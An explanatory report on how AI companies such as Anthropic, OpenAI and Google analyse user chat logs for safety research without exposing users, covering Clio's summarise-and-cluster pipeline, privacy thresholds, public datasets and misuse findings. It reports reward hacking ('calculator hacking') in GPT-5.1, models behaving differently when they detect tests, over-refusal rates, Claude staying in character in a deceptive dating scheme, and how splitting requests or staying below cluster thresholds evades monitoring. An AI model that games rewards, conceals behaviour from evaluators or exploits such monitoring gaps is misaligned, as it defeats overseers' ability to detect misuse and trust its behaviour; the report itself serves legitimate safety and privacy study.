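# Studying real user conversations for safety without violating user privacy

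## What do AI companies want to learn from users' conversations, and why is this sensitive?

A chatbot answers people's messages using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude and Microsoft runs Copilot. Companies like these usually keep conversation logs, which contain users' messages, the model's replies and the associated account data. Safety staff can study these logs to find out whether people are using the model to produce spam, whether harmless requests are going unanswered, or whether a new version misbehaves in a way no test caught. The same logs may also contain a user's medical diagnosis, details of a failing marriage or an employer's unpublished accounts. Learning from these records without exposing the people in them is partly an engineering problem and partly a legal one.

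### From the screen to the log

Suppose a veterinary nurse pastes her résumé into Claude and asks for a tighter version. The text travels to Anthropic's servers, where software passes it to the model along with any earlier messages in the conversation. Safety classifiers, which are models that score messages or conversations for harmful content and flag or block some of them, may process it too. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024) that Anthropic runs such classifiers in addition to training Claude to refuse harmful requests. So far only software has handled the résumé. Anthropic then stores the exchange with the account it came from.

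Whether a person ever reads a conversation depends largely on whether it was flagged. At Anthropic, by that 2024 account, a small number of designated staff on the Trust and Safety team, which enforces the company's usage rules, may open flagged conversations in a secure environment. An unflagged résumé can still end up in a research sample, but software usually processes it before a person sees any of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic process removed account identifiers and identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before OpenAI's researchers used them to study misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic's analysts mostly work with Clio, a system that groups similar conversations and shows written summaries of the groups. For safety investigations, a few authorised people can see Clio results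 that can be traced to individual accounts.

OpenAI says its study's sample excluded Temporary Chats, business customers and anyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve models. Anthropic says it excludes certain organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their conversations.

### What the companies are looking for

The most obvious thing AI companies look for is misuse, which can be impossible to see in any single conversation. For example, Anthropic's staff found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated, coordinated and producing spam, and removed them.

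The opposite error is over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request or a safety system blocks it. Tamkin and colleagues looked for it by comparing how often the classifiers flagged each group of similar conversations with how worrying Claude rated that group. Résumé advice was a common false alarm, so the nurse's request might well have been flagged. The researchers suspect that the personal details in a résumé look like those used to track and target people, which the rules forbid. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A flag doesn't always block a request, and the paper doesn't count the users who went without an answer, so these findings suggest where over-refusal may occur but don't measure it.

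Companies also want to find failures nobody thought to look for. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, showed what the company calls "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (collecting the reward that training offers without doing what the developers meant to reward). Williams and colleagues show that real conversations would have revealed it before release. They take de-identified conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour.

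Companies test models before release with prompts that staff write by hand, generate by machine or choose from past traffic because they caused trouble. These tests help show how a model behaves under strain, but they are a weak guide to ordinary use because they cover too few situations, the prompts are harder than what most users send, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues examined types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replaying real conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

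Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the replay method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. It forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. OpenAI could only discover this error by going back to the logs.

### Totals and accounts

The figure of 35.2 per 100,000 measures how common this is, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's name to calculate it. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A second model graded the final reply in each conversation, and the researchers published only rates and comparisons. The results cover only conversations without attached files, from consumer ChatGPT users who had left data sharing on.

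To find out who is behind a pattern of misuse, a company needs to know which accounts the conversations came from. Anthropic could stop the spam network only by finding the accounts behind it. For ordinary research, Clio discards any group that falls below an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of conversations or accounts a group must contain before anyone may see it. For enforcement, Anthropic turns off both this threshold and a final check that removes groups containing private details, but restricts who may see the results. A company that keeps research separate from enforcement can remove account names from any data it only wants to count.

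Many counts require knowing which conversations come from the same person, but not who that person is. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed roughly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months to see whether people's habits change. Software removed details such as email addresses and financial information, a code represented each user, and every published figure covered more than 200 users. This data was enough for the research, but it still linked months of each person's conversations under one code. Together, those conversations reveal more about the person than they would if mixed in with everyone else's.

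### The logs outsiders can read

Researchers outside the companies have relied heavily on two public collections of conversations. To build the first, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept terms on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then agree in a second window that the team could publish it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. They ran software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each address with a hash, a scrambled code that lets readers group conversations from one address without seeing the address.

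The second collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), also holds a million conversations. The team gathered them from April to August 2023 on its own free website, where visitors could try 25 models and compare two of them. Users consented through the site's terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal details but kept unsafe conversations for safety research. According to *RAW* (2026), the published data have no timestamps or user identifiers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a thousand similar requests came from a thousand people or from one.

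Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of prompts built on a single template, which scripts had probably submitted in bulk. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, and *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 of them came from someone running an automated agent through the free service. Anyone who counts WildChat conversations without checking for repeats will include this automated traffic in the total.

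The human users are not typical either. Zhao and colleagues warned that Hugging Face attracts people who work in IT, and that anonymity may attract people who want to say things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. LMSYS visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats their conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's occasional users and 3.5% among Copilot's. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heaviest users.

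Conversations in the public data are also shorter. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 paid volunteers, who had obtained copies under European data protection law. Those conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among comparably active WildChat users. People who know that strangers will read their words may also write differently. Still, when Williams and colleagues used WildChat in their replay method, the forecasts were weaker but remained informative.

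### How much people disclose

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) also used WildChat in *Trust No Bot*, a study of what people disclose to chatbots. They took 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, and ran a commercial Microsoft tool to detect personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details such as a name, address or account number that point to a particular person. They also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics and checked 20 of its positive labels per topic by hand; on the topics they kept, 87% of the checked labels were right. The tool detected PII in more than 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's makers had already run software to remove it. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on sensitive subjects that are not PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The tool found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests,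 tasks in which people tend to paste in existing documents.

The 70% figure probably overstates the exposure of real people. The tool counted names of organisations, and it could not tell a real person's name from a fictional character's in a collection full of story writing, much of it erotic. The figure is also historical and describes an unusual group of users. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that some of them may have chosen WildChat to hide what they were doing.

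Donated histories give a better view of ordinary use. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label them and found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. The share was above half in conversations about health, mental health, job searches and drafting emails. GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 79% of the time. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The two studies count different units and both depend on a model's judgement, so the similarity between 35% and 34.5% is a coincidence.

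Of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, 25% concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood, personality or state of mind. Personal identifiers accounted for 2%, and account credentials for slightly less. Even a tool that deleted every identifier would therefore leave most of the personal information in place.

Users regard their chatbot conversations as private. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts but below texts and phone calls.

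### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose the nurse continues. She asks how to explain in a covering letter why she is leaving her job after seven months. She writes that she works at the only veterinary practice on a small island, that the owner has been drinking since his wife's cancer came back, and that last month he gave a dog the wrong dose. Software then deletes the names of the nurse, the owner, the practice and the island. The result is de-identified data, which no longer contain direct identifiers but might still let someone recognise a person. A stranger would learn little from the text, but an islander who came across it would recognise the owner at once, and the owner would recognise the nurse, since few people have left his practice after seven months. The text is therefore not anonymous, because anonymity requires that nobody could identify a person from it by means reasonably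 likely to be used. This is also roughly the legal test.

Tamkin and colleagues account for this by defining private information to include anything that would identify a small group, such as a business of 15 people or a village of 100. This definition would cover the practice even if every name were removed. Applying it requires judging context, which a tool that searches for names and phone numbers can't do.

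Someone with a language model can also infer personal details from thousands of histories at once. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which 1,057 users had stated their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then asked a freely downloadable model to work out each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong answers and missed cases, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

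These results show only that the model could infer traits, since nobody tried to identify users by name. It could tell that users were Brazilian just because they wrote in Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers deleted place names before the test, which directly affects how to interpret the score for country. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It mistook half the women for men, often citing technical interests, and put no one aged 45 or over in the right age group. Anyone who acted on such guesses would reveal private traits of some users and be wrong about others.

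The log describes the island vet's drinking and his wife's illness, though neither of them ever used the chatbot. They didn't accept its terms of use, and they have no account from which to delete anything. However carefully a company obtains the nurse's consent, she can consent only for herself. Such cases are common. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, information about family and friends was the second most frequent type of personal data, just behind locations.

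## How can software find patterns in millions of conversations that nobody reads?

An islander could still recognise the veterinary nurse's letter with the names deleted. Anthropic's Clio is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the text away from analysts. In the version Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, a language model summarises each conversation, other software groups the summaries, and a language model then describes each group. An analyst who wants to know what people use Claude for sees thousands of short descriptions, each with a count.

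### Summarising each conversation

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers about every conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Clio then extracts facets, single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers a question about the conversation, such as which languages it uses, how worrying it is on a scale of 1 to 5, or what the user is asking for. The answer to the last question must be in English, be at most two sentences long, and leave out all proper nouns, including the names of people and places.

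Here is what this stage might produce from four invented conversations, one of them the nurse's.

| What the user wrote | Summary of the request | Language | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse asks how a covering letter should explain why she is leaving the island practice | Help explaining a short stay in a job in a covering letter | English | 1 |
| A baker in Lyon wants a letter applying to a hotel, which he names | Help writing a letter to apply for a kitchen job | French | 1 |
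| A student pastes in a program that never stops running | Help fixing a loop in a piece of code | English | 1 |
| A man asks how to poison his wife without anyone finding out | Ways to poison a spouse undetected; the assistant refused | English | 5 |

From here on, Clio uses only the summaries to group conversations. If the model followed its instructions, the summary no longer mentions the island, the owner's drinking or the hotel. Models don't always follow instructions, and one example summary that Tamkin and colleagues published, from a public conversation, still names the game Minecraft.

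### Grouping the summaries

To group similar requests, software must measure how close two texts are in meaning. Clio does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The model that produces them was trained on a very large number of text pairs to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Clio's model, which anyone can download, turns each summary into 768 numbers. Counting shared words would work badly, because the nurse's summary and the baker's have few words in common.

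These numbers work like coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a flat map, and 768 fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, where distance has the same meaning. Suppose each summary had only two numbers, with (0.9, 0.1) for the nurse, (0.8, 0.2) for the baker, (0.1, 0.9) for the student and (0.3, 0.2) for the man asking about poison. The nurse's point is 0.14 from the baker's and 1.13 from the student's, so the nurse's and baker's letters belong together.

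Clio then sorts the points into clusters with a standard method called k-means, where k is the number of clusters the analyst chooses. The software picks k starting points as centres and assigns every summary to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its assigned summaries and reassigns all the summaries. It repeats these two steps until no summary changes cluster. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between summaries and their centres.

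With k = 2 and the nurse's and student's points as the starting centres, the baker's point joins the nurse's cluster. The man's point is 0.61 from the nurse's and 0.73 from the student's, so it joins the nurse's cluster too. That cluster's centre moves to (0.67, 0.17), no point changes cluster, and the procedure stops with the man's question about poison grouped with the job letters. K-means has no category for outliers, so it assigns every summary to the nearest centre, however far away that is. A real run has thousands of clusters, and the man's question would land in a more plausible one, perhaps among questions about safe doses of medicine.

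The grouping also depends on what the summaries describe. If the analyst had asked how users write their prompts, the nurse might have been grouped with the student. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations rarely form separate clusters. They keep their values of k (the number of clusters) secret because anyone running many accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

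### Titles, levels and a map

At this stage, a cluster is only a list of summaries. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a title that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The nurse's and the baker's conversations might now be in "Write job application letters", the student's in "Fix errors in beginners' programs" and the man's in "Answer questions about medicine doses".

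Nobody can browse thousands of titles comfortably, so Clio arranges them in levels. It makes embeddings of the titles and descriptions and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, places every cluster in the category that fits best, and renames each category to match what it now contains. Clio repeats this until only a few dozen categories or fewer remain at the top. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level:

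(number at the top ÷ number at the bottom)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has 100 clusters. The cluster "Write job application letters" might sit under "Help with job hunting and careers", which might sit under "Help with business and professional writing".

Finally, Clio draws a map. A program reduces each list of 768 numbers to two, keeping similar conversations close together where it can. Analysts can zoom in on the map or colour it by any other facet. They could see what share of the job letters were in French, or which regions of the map had high concern scores, but they could not open the nurse's conversation. The map is only for browsing and does not affect the clusters.

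### Four layers of protection

Suppose the small model makes a mistake and the nurse's summary still mentions the only veterinary practice on a small island. Clio's first layer of protection, the instruction to leave out private details, has failed.

The second layer, the aggregation threshold, deletes clusters that are too small. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one talkative person could otherwise fill a cluster alone, so the nurse's summary is kept only if enough other people's summaries are in the same cluster. The third layer acts when Claude writes the title and description, again under instructions to omit private details. Claude receives only 50 of the cluster's summaries, so if there are 400, the nurse's has a one-in-eight chance of being included. In the fourth layer, a model rates each finished title and description from 1 (it could identify a person or a very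 small group) to 5 (it contains no identifying details), and Clio removes any cluster that reveals private information. Anthropic's own tests found no private details in what was left, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract such details from systems of this kind.

The threshold resembles k-anonymity, a rule for publishing tables of personal data that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. (This k is unrelated to the k in k-means.) A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of identifying details in it, such as postcode, birth year and sex. With k = 10, someone who knows all three details about a neighbour can narrow the search to no fewer than ten rows.

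Clio can't offer this guarantee, because it publishes free text. A description of a cluster of 400 job letters could still mention an island that only one person wrote about. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity are difficult to apply to this kind of output, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests of the result. A large cluster also doesn't hide what all its members have in common. If a cluster showed that people in one small religious community were asking about debt, it would reveal something about the community without identifying anyone in it. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the remaining risks.

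They don't say how high their thresholds are. *CLIOPATRA* uses 50 conversations as an example. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used the same threshold for 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, dropping any cluster with fewer than 50. This was an extra precaution, because their system, Urania, already limits mathematically how much one conversation can affect the results.

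### Accuracy and cost

Clio's descriptions are of little use if they don't match the conversations, and analysts can't open a few conversations to check. Tamkin and colleagues tested the descriptions' accuracy in two ways.

In the first test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 broad subjects that the researchers had chosen. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the subjects, then matched each cluster to the subject that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On 19,488 artificial conversations about 18 harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop mostly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which affected both the summaries and the test conversations. Some of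 the harmful subjects also overlapped.

That test gave Clio the list of broad subjects. When Clio had to invent its own top-level categories, most were sensible, though it filed many questions about geopolitics under an accurate but useless title, "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

In the second test, human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate (93% for conversations picked at random and 98% for those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged). Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful ones. The reviewers also rated how worrying the 200 conversations were, and their ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.84. They then checked 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations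 in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster. That is accurate enough to estimate how common job letters are, but not to decide what to do about one user. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Summarising accounted for $45 of this because it is the only step in which a model processes every conversation in full. The estimate assumes conversations of about 750 words and one model-written facet for each, so asking the model more questions about each conversation costs more.

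Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their questions for Clio on Claude Haiku 4.5, a successor to the small model of 2024. Clio's output has also changed. The 2024 version did not support analysis by location, whereas the data Shao and colleagues received covered 153 countries.

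Their study also shows how outsiders can use Clio. The Stanford University team wrote most of the questions, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received the sizes and descriptions of 891 clusters, and tables showing how the facets overlapped, but no conversations. They learned, for example, that 49.7% of conversations contained some misunderstanding, error or failed attempt.

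A figure like that depends heavily on how the question is worded. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations from WildChat, and at first the model agreed with the human answers only 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100%, but they measured this on the same ten conversations they used to revise the questions, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. On some scales from 1 to 5, the model also kept choosing 3, so the team switched to scales from 1 to 6, which have no middle option.

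### Counting with fixed categories

Clustering is good at finding patterns nobody thought to look for. It is less suited to measuring change, because each run on new data groups the conversations afresh and generates new titles. If the cluster "Write job application letters" shrinks between two runs, people may be writing fewer letters, or some of those conversations may have moved to a neighbouring cluster.

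The alternative is to choose the categories first and have a model sort every message into them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of use to more than 70%. These figures can be compared because the definition of work stayed the same throughout. They also found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

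The messages date from May 2024 to June 2025. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard centre associated with one of the researchers, puts the sample at about 1.1 million de-identified conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news report on the study, says the team drew 1.58 million messages from those conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the figure as 1.5 million conversations, perhaps because it counted messages.

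The privacy rules were simpler than Clio's. Software removed personally identifiable information from the messages, five automated classifiers labelled them, and no one on the research team saw users' messages. A classifier that can only output fixed labels such as "writing" or "practical guidance" can't repeat an identifying detail like the name of an island. This avoids the main weakness of Clio's free text, although a count that covers very few people can still expose someone.

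But the study can find only what its categories allow for. OpenAI's scheme has 24 topics. Another study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied them to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It objects that "Practical Guidance" covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice, and that the categories reflect what the company considers important. It uses them anyway so that its results can be compared with OpenAI's. The problem would be worse for a safety team, because the classifiers would file a new kind of fraud under "writing" along with the nurse's letter.

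Researchers often combine the two methods. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs that relying on Claude was disempowering people. A screener selected 110,233 of 1,499,397 interactions (7.35%) from one week in December 2025 for closer analysis. Classifiers then graded these on fixed scales, and Clio-style summaries described what happened in them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), part of its regular series on how people use Claude, also added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced.

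### Google's ATLAS study

The largest study of this kind, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), also combines clusters with fixed categories. It covers 14,653,926 de-identified interactions from two weeks in April 2026. About a third came from each of three sources: the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and the service developers use to send requests to Gemini.

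Google removes personal details before any model summarises the text, whereas Clio relies on the summarising model to leave them out. Filters delete contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and random codes replace the identifiers in the logs. Gemini then labels each interaction as related to paid work or not, and summarises it. The system then discards the full text.

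ATLAS also clusters summaries differently. It links each summary to others like it and merges the closest neighbours step by step, up to a target size, as long as they are similar enough. A summary that resembles nothing else can therefore remain alone, whereas k-means would force it into a cluster. ATLAS then deletes it, along with every other cluster that has fewer than 10 users. The same minimum applies to any combination of details, such as one occupation in one country. Without this rule, an analyst could start from a large cluster and narrow it down to a single person.

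After these deletions, 550,407 clusters remained, with an average of 27 interactions each. Since each has at least 10, more than half must have fewer than 50, and a threshold of 50 conversations would have removed them. Google's lower threshold keeps far more detail, but groups each person with fewer others.

Finally, Gemini matches each cluster to entries in official US lists of occupations, work tasks and daily activities, so economists can compare AI use with employment or with how people spend their time. To measure how accurate this step is, the researchers had Gemini write 18,801 artificial requests for known tasks and activities, some fragmentary or full of typing errors. The system correctly separated work from other uses 93.7% of the time. It chose the right broad occupational group out of 23 for 72% of clusters, the right job title out of 1,016 for 42%, and the right task out of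 18,797 for 23%.

Some of these errors are debatable. Someone preparing a department's budget could be a manager or a financial specialist, and Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which 17% of American workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's broad occupation. They also note that artificial requests may be too easy to classify, since Gemini may recognise cues in text it wrote. The same doubt applies to Clio's 94%, because Claude both wrote and sorted those conversations. In a second check, three people classified 120 clusters by broad occupational group, and Gemini agreed with the majority 85% of the time.

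ATLAS studies the economy, and its design makes it a poor source for safety research. It leaves out requests that got no answer, including those Gemini blocked for breaking Google's rules, so the data contain neither the misuse Google stopped nor the harmless requests it blocked by mistake. Shao and colleagues' sample has a similar gap because Anthropic first removed the conversations that broke its usage rules, which were fewer than 5%.

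### What these methods miss

Every protection removes some information that a researcher might want. Iscenko and colleagues found 143 languages in their data but say the true number is higher, because the threshold deletes languages with few users. Clio may lose clusters about public figures or particular organisations. Shao and colleagues could count how often conversations went wrong, but they couldn't follow an individual conversation from the first misunderstanding to the end.

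A summary can also describe accurately what a user wrote but miss what they meant. The model may overlook sarcasm or slang, or fail to recognise a reference to recent news. More seriously, it has only the user's word for the purpose of a request. If the man who wants to poison his wife says he is writing a crime novel, the summary will probably describe help with a crime novel, and the software will group his conversation with those of real novelists. If someone splits a harmful project between several companies' chatbots, each company has only a part that looks harmless.

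Even if he is honest about his purpose, the man is almost certain to escape notice in such a study. Suppose that a company handles 100 million conversations in a month, runs Clio on a random sample of one million, and sets the minimum cluster size at 50 conversations. His conversation has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. If it is included, it may fall into a small cluster with other questions about poisoning. If that cluster has fewer than 50 conversations, Clio deletes it and no analyst learns that it existed. Users would have to hold about 5,000 such conversations that month for 50 to appear in the sample. If the man asked 60 times and all 60 conversations were in the sample, they would meet the minimum number of conversations but not the minimum number of accounts.

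His question may instead end up in a large cluster, say with 399 harmless ones about medicine doses. It then passes the threshold, but there is an 87.5% chance that it isn't among the 50 summaries used to write the title. Even if it is, the title still has to describe the cluster as a whole. The concern scores don't help either, because the average of 399 conversations rated 1 and one rated 5 is only 1.01.

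Anthropic removes the threshold when it uses Clio for enforcement. Doing so here would keep the small cluster but would not make the man any easier to find in the large one. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To find one, a company needs safety classifiers, which score each conversation separately.

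## What have such studies found about misuse, over-refusal and new risks?

When Anthropic's staff use Clio to look for misuse, they switch off the aggregation threshold and the final privacy audit, and they can trace clusters back to accounts. Enforcement would hardly work without these changes. The threshold removes clusters that come from too few accounts, so it would delete one in which four accounts had sent ten thousand near-identical requests, which a safety team wants to see. The audit would delete a cluster whose description named the person that a group of accounts was harassing. Staff also need to know which accounts to ban.

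Safety runs also cover more traffic than Anthropic's published research on how people use Claude. That research covers individual consumers, whereas safety runs include some of the requests that developers send to Claude from their own software. Safety runs still exclude certain organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic may not store their conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a tool like Clio for inappropriate monitoring, and that some users may find it invasive. They reply that only a few authorised staff can see the results, that Anthropic collects and keeps no more data than Clio needs, and that the company has published how Clio works. The software withholds small clusters from analysts in ordinary research, but in safety work users' privacy depends on staff following the rules.

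### Misuse spread across many accounts

The spam network described earlier, which asked Claude for search-engine keywords, was one of three cases that Tamkin and colleagues report from Clio's early use. Anyone with a small online shop might ask for such keywords, and only the number of accounts asking about one topic looked odd. In the second case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation did break the rules, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the third case, a group was reselling access to Claude. Its customers presumably asked ordinary questions, but the amount of traffic from several accounts stood out.

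Simple text-matching tools would have missed several of these attempts because of how the operators formatted their prompts. Clio still grouped them because it uses embeddings to compare meaning. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic removed, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people, in about 2.36 million messages. Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to make video calls and do other things Claude couldn't. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play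 or companion app, so no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

Those 25,000 people thought they were writing to a date. Like the island vet and his wife, they ended up in an AI company's logs without agreeing to anything.

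Other operators split their work into pieces that looked harmless. When an Iranian operator building surveillance tools made openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine out of ten. Claude's safeguards were less effective once the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic says in an earlier threat report that its staff investigated cases like these by combining classifiers with Clio and with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries.

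These reports show that such misuse happens, but not how common it is. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample was also selective. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the attackers' methods may differ from those in the other banned accounts. Companies also hold back some findings for safety reasons. When outside researchers used Clio in 2026, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got round its safeguards. This affected fewer than 5% of categories and conversations in each study.

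One company's logs also show only part of an operation. The dating studio used other companies' models to make its profile pictures and suggest replies for its paid workers to send. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also says that such operations seldom use only one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

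A ban does not always end the harm. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the agency's own computers with other models, so the ban stopped the user's work on it but did not stop the agency from using it.

### False alarms and misses

Tamkin and colleagues found the false alarms about résumés by comparing each cluster's average concern score, which Claude assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Clusters with higher concern scores tended to have more of their conversations flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that concern scores account for about half (0.71 squared) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

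The errors may be in the other half. For example, the classifiers might flag 30 of the 200 conversations in a cluster about setting up a firewall, even though the cluster's average concern is 1.2. If clusters that harmless usually have almost no flags, an analyst would suspect false alarms. A cluster with an average concern of 4 and hardly any flags would suggest that the classifiers were missing conversations they should flag.

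Besides résumés and Dungeons & Dragons statistics, the false alarms included programming questions about security and networking, and requests for help choosing a profile picture. The misses mostly involved sex and violence. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests that the classifiers missed.

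This method assumes Claude's score is correct. If Claude and the classifiers make the same mistake, their numbers agree and nobody looks at the cluster. Human reviewers' ratings correlated well with Claude's, as the last section described, but that comparison covered only 200 conversations, too few to test most of the thousands of topics that Clio finds.

### How often do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

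A flagged conversation may still get an answer, so anyone studying over-refusal has to count refusals separately from flags. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three points at which a request can fail: a classifier can stop it before or during the answer, the model can write a refusal, or a filter can withhold the finished text. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Reading only the model's replies would have missed almost three-quarters of these failures.

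Searching replies for stock phrases of refusal doesn't work well either. Across a wider set of prompts, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two other models that read the full replies put it at 20.9%. The search overcounted because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers. It undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with 11.5% from the full replies, because Opus 5 refuses in a conversational style that the search misses.

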